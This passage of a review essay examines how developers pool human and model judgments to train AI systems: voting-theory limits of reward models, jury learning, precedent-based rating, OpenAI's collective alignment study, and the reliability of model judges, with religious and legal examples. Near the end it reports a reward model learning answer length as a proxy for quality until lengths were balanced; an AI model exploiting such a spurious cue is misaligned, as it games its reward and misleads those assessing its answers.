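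The drift penalty can make the distortion from standard training grow exponentially in $\beta$. In Gölz and colleagues' example, one answer appears in most of the comparisons, but the starting model almost never gives it. The reward model mainly learns how the other answers fare against that one, and can misrank them against each other. The drift penalty then stops the trained model from giving the common answer, so it chooses among the answers whose scores are least reliable. If the answers in a pair are not drawn independently, the distortion has no upper limit. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can get when the compared answers come from the starting model.

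An alternative method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the lowest possible distortion with or without the penalty. It doesn't use scores, but looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a head-to-head vote. Without the penalty, it would give each answer a third of the time in the three-rater cycle and would always give A in the 55–45 case. Its guarantee covers only the worst case. In the first of the two populations above, always giving A would yield barely more than half the value of always giving B. A mix is also awkward for religious rulings, because a user could ask the same question twice and get two different rulings.

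These bounds concern users' satisfaction. They assume that satisfaction can be compared between people and that the raters are drawn from the users. Lay annotators who rate answers for Maliki users are not drawn from those users. Satisfaction is also the wrong measure for a doctrinal question, because a user may be satisfied with a false account of what their Church teaches.

### Ways around the theorems

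The impossibility theorems allow for any combination of preferences, but real preferences may be more orderly. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, discusses single-peaked preferences as one way around the theorems. Preferences are single-peaked when the answers lie on a line, for example from strict to lenient, and each rater likes an answer less the further it is from their favourite. With an odd number of raters, majority voting then never produces a cycle, and the middle rater's favourite beats every other answer. This model may suit questions of degree, such as how firmly to warn a user about debt. It does not suit choices between options with no natural order, such as accuracy, kindness and referral, or four schools of law.

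The usual training can still go against the majority when preferences are orderly. In the 55–45 case, preferences are single-peaked along the line from A through B to C, with no cycle, but the Bradley–Terry model still ranks B above the majority's choice.

Asking raters for more information is a more general remedy. With one comparison per person, a group of indifferent raters looks the same as a group split evenly between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of rater in a population and how common each is. Asking for the best of three answers also reveals more than a pairwise choice, and the time a rater takes may indicate how strongly they feel. In the Maliki example, 20% of raters would pick the Maliki ruling almost every time they saw it, which would distinguish them from people clicking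 at random.

To use this information, the developer has to keep each rater's labels linked and choose a method that draws on the links. Gölz and colleagues show that many standard voting rules, including Borda count, do no better than the same lower limit however many comparisons each person makes. A developer who knows the types still has to decide how to weigh them. If one answer is worth 2 to everybody and another is worth 3 to half and 1 to the rest, the averages are equal, but a developer who cares about inequality will prefer the first. More detailed ballots also do not correct ignorance, since a rater who misunderstands Catholic teaching can report that misunderstanding in detail.

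A more radical reply is that pooled labels need not express a coherent view. People who disagree often settle on wording that none of them would have written, and it can serve them well for years. The survey of views about baptism is a compromise of this kind. Gölz and colleagues describe the reward model as fitting a "mythical user" who stands in for real people, but on this view, if real users find the answers acceptable, it does not matter that no such person exists. The theorems do not refute this reply, because they show only that no rule meets every condition, and a developer can decide which condition to give up. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) make that decision explicit by designing training penalties that follow different voting rules, including Copeland's.

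The reply works best for a single evaluative question. Across many questions, a model trained on pooled labels can give a user inconsistent answers, even when most raters supported each one. It might tell the boyfriend on Monday that his infant baptism was real and on Tuesday advise him to be baptised for the first time, though neither a Catholic nor a Baptist would tell him both.

Halpern and colleagues describe training several reward models instead of one, so that each is consistent and together they reproduce the disagreement among the raters. A system could then show the user several answers or choose the model that best fits the user's stated views. For the boyfriend, that would mean one consistent Catholic account and one consistent Baptist account. But a developer who groups raters only by their clicks can't distinguish a shared misconception from a shared faith, and will train a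 separate model for the misconception too.

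## Trials of other ways to collect and combine judgments

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that uses raters' labels and what they reported about themselves to predict how each of them would judge a new item. The developer then chooses whose predicted judgments count.

### Choosing a jury of predicted raters

The system learned from 107,620 social media comments. Five people from a pool of 17,280 rated the toxicity of each comment from 0 to 4. The raters also gave details such as their gender, race, politics and whether religion was important to them. Two raters of the same comment disagreed 36% of the time about whether it was toxic at all. The system predicts a rating from the text of the comment, the groups the rater belongs to and the rater's own past ratings.

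To get a verdict, the developer describes who should fill 12 seats, for example six conservatives and six liberals. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each jury and takes the median of the 100 averages. It can also search for the smallest change in the jury's makeup that would reverse the verdict.

Suppose a developer used this system to rate how misleading an answer is and counted an average above 1 as misleading. The answer tells the user that the boyfriend's infant baptism was real. The system predicts that Catholic jurors would rate it 0.4 and Baptist jurors would rate it 2.0.

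| Jury | Average rating | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 8 Catholics, 4 Baptists | 0.93 | Acceptable |
| 7 Catholics, 5 Baptists | 1.07 | Misleading |

One seat reverses the verdict, so whoever allots the seats has in effect decided whether the baptism was real.

Gordon and colleagues tested the predictions on comments that the system had not seen. On the five-point scale, a standard classifier's predictions of an individual's rating were off by 0.90 on average, compared with 0.81 for a version given only the rater's groups and 0.61 for the full system. Groups account for less than a third of the improvement, and the rest came from learning each person's habits. But the developer chooses jurors by group, and averaging over 100 random juries cancels out much of the difference between individual members. The developer's main control over the verdict is therefore group membership, the weaker predictor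 of ratings. A rater's denomination might predict judgments about baptism much better than race or politics predicts judgments about toxicity, but this can't be determined from these data.

In a trial with online moderators, 16 designed usable juries. On average, the share of non-white jurors was 2.9 times the share of non-white raters in the original dataset. The juries reached a different verdict from the standard classifier on 13.6% of comments, mostly ones on which the original raters had also disagreed more. Gordon and colleagues attribute the different verdicts to the juries' diversity. However, the comparison changed the model as well as the jury, and two models will differ on some borderline comments whatever the jury's makeup. Testing a jury with the same makeup as the original raters would have separated the two effects.

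Gordon and colleagues want developers to take responsibility for the choice of jury and to publish its composition. They warn that a developer could leave out a group that matters, or use the jury to avoid blame for a decision. The developer can choose every juror, unlike in American courts, where opposing parties argue over who sits on a jury.

Even a well-chosen jury will reproduce its members' mistakes. If most evangelical raters believe that people are born innocent, the system will predict that they prefer an answer saying so. A developer could reserve seats for people with theological training, but Lin and colleagues found that specialists can be hard to predict.

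### Precedents that bind

A developer can keep the same judges and change what they compare. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) gave people past decisions in place of written rules. For each new case, a computer finds the 15 past cases with the most similar text. The rater marks each one as a precedent or as different in some way that matters. The decisions in the precedents then settle the new case, so the rater never chooses the outcome.

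The researchers tested this with 95 people. Members of three communities on Reddit, a discussion site, decided whether to keep or remove comments, and two groups recruited online rated the toxicity of posts. For comparison, participants also made decisions from written guidelines. A language model also did both tasks. A decision counted as accurate if it matched what the same community or group had decided before.

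| Group | Gain over written rules, people (points) | Gain over written rules, model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Had seen toxic content but not been a target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Had seen toxic content and been a target | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| Coronavirus forum | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Games forum | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| Forum that judges personal conflicts | 3.3 | 10.6 |

Chen and Zhang report significant gains in every group but the last. After a standard correction for testing five groups, the model's four gains remain significant, but at most one of the people's gains does. Chen and Zhang suspect precedents helped less in the last forum because its moderators tolerate ambiguity and tend to be lenient.

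Participants also gave their own verdict after reviewing the past cases. In the four groups where binding precedents helped, these free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than decisions made from written rules. The gain therefore seems to have come from taking the final decision away from the rater. In the forum about personal conflicts, only the free verdicts improved, by 20 points.

Binding precedents suit doctrinal questions when a recognised authority made the earlier decisions. A Catholic canon lawyer could rule on a few hundred cases of doubtful baptism, and lay annotators could match new questions to those rulings. But deciding which differences matter can take training. A lay annotator might decide that a precedent doesn't apply because a nurse performed the baptism, although Catholic teaching allows anyone to baptise in an emergency.

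Searching by similar text can also retrieve the wrong precedent, because a Hanafi and a Shafi'i user could ask about the funeral prayer in almost the same words and need opposite rulings. Chen and Zhang point out that legal databases record details such as a case's jurisdiction, which their general measure of similarity leaves out. A developer would have to sort religious precedents by school before searching them. On evaluative questions, following precedent makes a group consistent with its past decisions, which helps only if those decisions were good.

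### Using cases to question lawyers

Researchers can also use cases to learn what specialists consider when they judge an answer. For *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But* (2024), Cheong, Xia and colleagues held seven online workshops with 20 legal experts: 12 attorneys, four law teachers, three students and a researcher. The team collected 33 realistic questions from an online legal forum and from legal practice. In one, a user who had taken a lie detector test while being questioned about a crime asked whether a court could admit the results.

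Each expert saw 20 of the questions and picked two to four. For each, they either chose among seven kinds of reply, from refusal to recommending an action, or wrote their own, and they noted what had influenced them. The group then discussed its choices for about half an hour.

Cheong and colleagues drew 25 considerations from the workshops and sorted them into four categories: the user, the question, the AI system's abilities and the effects on society. The considerations include where the user lives, how much is at stake, whether the matter is criminal or civil, and whether the conversation stays confidential. The experts disagreed about some replies but generally preferred that the chatbot give information rather than a verdict. Some wanted it to ask follow-up questions until the user had a clearer question to take further.

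The considerations could become rubric criteria, and several would also apply to religion, where the user's tradition matters as jurisdiction does in law. The workshops are weaker evidence of how much lawyers agree, because the twenty experts each picked only two to four questions. They made 40 to 80 judgments in all, or about one or two per question. Lawyers also have a professional interest in how much legal advice a chatbot gives, but their concerns about liability or confidentiality may still be valid.

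### Asking the public about principles

The lawyers were judging how a chatbot should behave, which is largely an evaluative question. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) put similar questions to the public. The company recruited about 1,000 English readers living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person reviewed between five and 20 prompts for which the best behaviour may be subjective. For every prompt, they ranked four answers by their own preference, explained the ranking, scored ready-made criteria and wrote their own.

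OpenAI had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, which the participants did not review. People agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement is hard to interpret because the model had already been trained on human preferences, as OpenAI acknowledges. That training, rather than the Spec, may partly explain why the model agreed with participants. OpenAI could check this by having the same model rank the answers without the Spec. If agreement barely fell, the Spec would explain little of it.

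OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model suggested edits to the Spec and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. Unlike the automated method, the researcher noticed that participants would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent.

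The company's internal reviewers then decided which proposals to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI revised its guidance on political content but held back proposals to allow tailored political content and erotica for adults. OpenAI explains that people who judge one conversation at a time may not consider wider risks, such as large-scale political manipulation. That is a fair reason for review, but it left the public with only an advisory role. OpenAI also did not ask participants whether the final wording reflected what they meant.

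This design rightly treats lay people as authorities on their own values. Participants need no theological training to say whether they want a chatbot to offer its own opinion on infant baptism, or how bluntly it should contradict a user. But their votes cannot determine whether the Catholic Church recognises the boyfriend's baptism. Criticism of conspiracy theories involves both values and facts, because the public can decide how gently a chatbot should correct a false claim but not whether the claim is true.

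The study also reveals little about the most contested values because OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared. OpenAI postponed disputes in which no single default would satisfy everyone, and suggests that future work could define several defaults for different value systems.

### Model judges on questions without consensus

OpenAI needed a model to apply the Spec because the project involved hundreds of thousands of rankings. Many developers go further and replace lay annotators with model judges. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested whether such judges recognise questions that divide people. They searched ten datasets for questions with two defensible answers, including moral dilemmas, political controversies and questions on which websites conflict, such as "Were Adam and Eve real historical figures?"

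Five models took part in several roles. When answering directly, they could agree, disagree or call the matter debatable. As judges, they read two short essays, one for each side, and either picked the better essay or scored each from 0 to 10. They also judged a three-round debate between two copies of a model. The table shows how often two of the models stayed neutral, by calling a matter debatable, declaring a tie or giving equal scores.

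| Questions | Model | Answering | Picking an essay | Scoring essays | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting websites | GPT-4o | 85% | 3% | 34% | 35% |
| Conflicting websites | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 80% | 1% | 60% | 10% |
| Political controversies | GPT-4o | 94% | 18% | 23% | 28% |
| Political controversies | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90% | 1% | 18% | 11% |
| Moral dilemmas | GPT-4o | 84% | 39% | 34% | 30% |
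| Moral dilemmas | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 40% | 3% | 60% | 1% |

Radharapu and colleagues conclude that the neutrality of a model's answers may be only a façade. The table supports a narrower conclusion, because answering a question and judging essays are different tasks. Somebody who thinks the existence of Adam and Eve is debatable can still find one essay better argued than the other. The instructions told judges to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, and Radharapu and colleagues found that the judges prioritized reasoning and presentation over the position taken. The answering task also included an explicit neutral option, and GPT-4o often picked a side without it.

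The result still matters for training, because a judge that declares a tie in 3% of pairs picks a winner in the other 97%. If the judge also tends to favour one position, the reward model will learn that position. Radharapu and colleagues give examples of such tendencies, including utilitarian reasoning in moral dilemmas and answering "no" when scientific evidence is mixed.

The test by Radharapu and colleagues is also limited because only four of its ten datasets recorded how people's answers had split, and its models date from 2024 or earlier. They concede, too, that people may disagree about which questions lack a consensus. For example, some churches have a definite teaching about Adam and Eve, so a judge would be wrong to declare a tie if the user had asked what one of those churches teaches.

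### When agreement with people is the wrong test

Developers usually defend model judges by showing that they agree with human raters. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, argue that this defence is weaker than it looks. In the social sciences, from which they borrow their terms, a measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it captures what the researcher means to measure. Agreement with human raters supports a model judge's validity only if the human ratings were valid themselves.

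Chehbouni and colleagues' main example is SummEval, a collection of human ratings of news summaries that researchers often use to check model judges. The original raters compared several summaries at a time and scored each from 1 to 5 for fluency, meaning well-written and grammatical sentences. Three later papers tested model judges on the same collection. One defined fluency differently, another gave no definition, and the third described the low end of the scale as "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. The papers also used different scales. A correlation between the models' scores and the human ones therefore does not show that people and models were judging the same quality.

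The problem is worse where lay annotators lack the knowledge to judge. Suppose they choose the doctrinally correct answer in 60% of pairs. One model judge copies their choice 90% of the time, regardless of which answer is correct, and another always chooses the correct answer.

| | Agrees with lay annotators | Chooses the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge that copies lay annotators | 90% | 58% |
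| Judge that is always right | 60% | 100% |

A developer who selects the judge that agrees most with lay annotators will reject a perfectly accurate one. Agreement with lay annotators works better as a test for tone and clarity, which lay people can judge.

Chehbouni and colleagues' position paper identifies a specific risk in using model judges with rubrics. It cites research in which models relied on their own definition of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, and confused separate criteria such as fluency and relevance. An answer's warmth could likewise raise the score a model judge gives it for doctrine. The paper is based on a selective reading of the literature, so it does not show how often model judges fail.

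### Legal reward models built on model judges

Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, gave their judges material to check answers against. They began with 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with a reference answer and a supporting passage from a guide for court judges. For each question, they prepared six sets of passages, three with the supporting passage among irrelevant ones and three without it. Four models answered from each set, producing 2,400 answers.

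A model judge first recorded whether each answer attempted the question or declined. It then marked the attempts for faithfulness to the passages, correctness against the reference answer, and completeness. A fixed rule turned these marks into preference labels. If the supporting passage was missing, the rule ranked declining above answering. If the passage was present, the rule ranked any attempt above declining and compared two attempts on faithfulness, then correctness, then completeness.

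Three more models repeated the marking, so the researchers could see how far the four judges agreed.

| What the judges marked | Raw agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted or declined | 99.9% | 50.1% | 1.00 |
| Correctness | 94.2% | 74.7% | 0.77 |
| Completeness | 91.5% | 69.4% | 0.72 |
| Faithfulness | 84.3% | 74.7% | 0.38 |

Franzone and colleagues attribute the low kappa for faithfulness to skewed labels, since the judges marked 86% of attempts as fully supported. The skew explains why kappa is so far below the raw agreement, but not why it was lower for faithfulness than for correctness, because chance agreement was the same for both. The judges disagreed on 15.7% of comparisons for faithfulness and 5.8% for correctness. They had a reference answer for judging correctness, but to judge faithfulness they had to search up to ten passages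 and decide whether a claim had full, partial or no support.

The researchers also report that when they rebuilt the preference labels from the other judges' marks, 91.7% stayed the same and only 1.2% reversed. But the labels that required legal reading were much less stable than the labels overall. Of the 1,220 labels, 957 depended only on whether an answer attempted the question, which is easy to see. If 99.8% of those stayed the same, as the researchers report for labels of this kind, then only about 62% of the 263 that required legal reading did. Most of the rest became ties.

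Training on the labels worked only after the researchers balanced the lengths of the answers. Refusals averaged about 11 tokens (words or parts of words) and attempts often ran to about 100, so a model could learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Training on the original legal labels raised the accuracy of Ministral-8B, a small open model, from 59.3% to 61.9%. After the researchers rewrote answers to balance their lengths and added general examples, accuracy reached 84.9%. Accuracy here means matching labels from a model judge on test pairs rewritten in the same way.

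Some of the improvement carried over to American law. On yes-or-no questions about housing statutes, the trained model's accuracy rose from 54% to 70%. Before training, it had answered "yes" almost every time. On bar exam questions, which involve more complicated facts, it gained only about four points.

No lawyer checked the judges' marks, and Franzone and colleagues accept that agreement among models cannot replace such a check. If two judges made independent mistakes equally often, 94.2% agreement on correctness would imply that each was right about 97% of the time. But the judges may have learned from much of the same text, so they may agree because they made the same mistake. Using judges from different companies reduces this risk only if their training differs in ways that affect those mistakes. A lawyer's marks on a random sample of answers, including some on which all four judges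 agree, would show how many mistakes the judges share.

### The methods compared

The table sets out how each method assigns authority and how far researchers have tested it.

| Method | Who decides | What it records | Question it suits | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jury learning | The developer, by choosing the jury | A predicted rating for each juror | Evaluative and presentation | Better predictions of individual toxicity ratings; no test on doctrine |
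| Case law grounding | Whoever made the past decisions | Which past cases a rater accepts as precedents | Doctrinal, if an authority made those decisions | Gains in four of five groups on moderation and toxicity |
| Workshops with legal experts | The developer, advised by specialists | Preferred kinds of reply and the reasons for them | Evaluative, on how a chatbot should respond | 25 considerations from 20 experts; few judgments per case |
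| Collective alignment | OpenAI, advised by the public | Rankings, explanations and criteria | Evaluative and presentation | About 80% agreement with a model's reading of the Spec |
| Model judge without a reference answer | The model, within the developer's instructions | A winner or a score | Presentation, if checked against users | Often picks a winner on questions that divide people |
| Model judge with a reference answer | Whoever wrote the reference answer | Separate marks for correctness, faithfulness and completeness | Doctrinal | Kappa of 0.77 on correctness and 0.38 on faithfulness among models; no check by lawyers |
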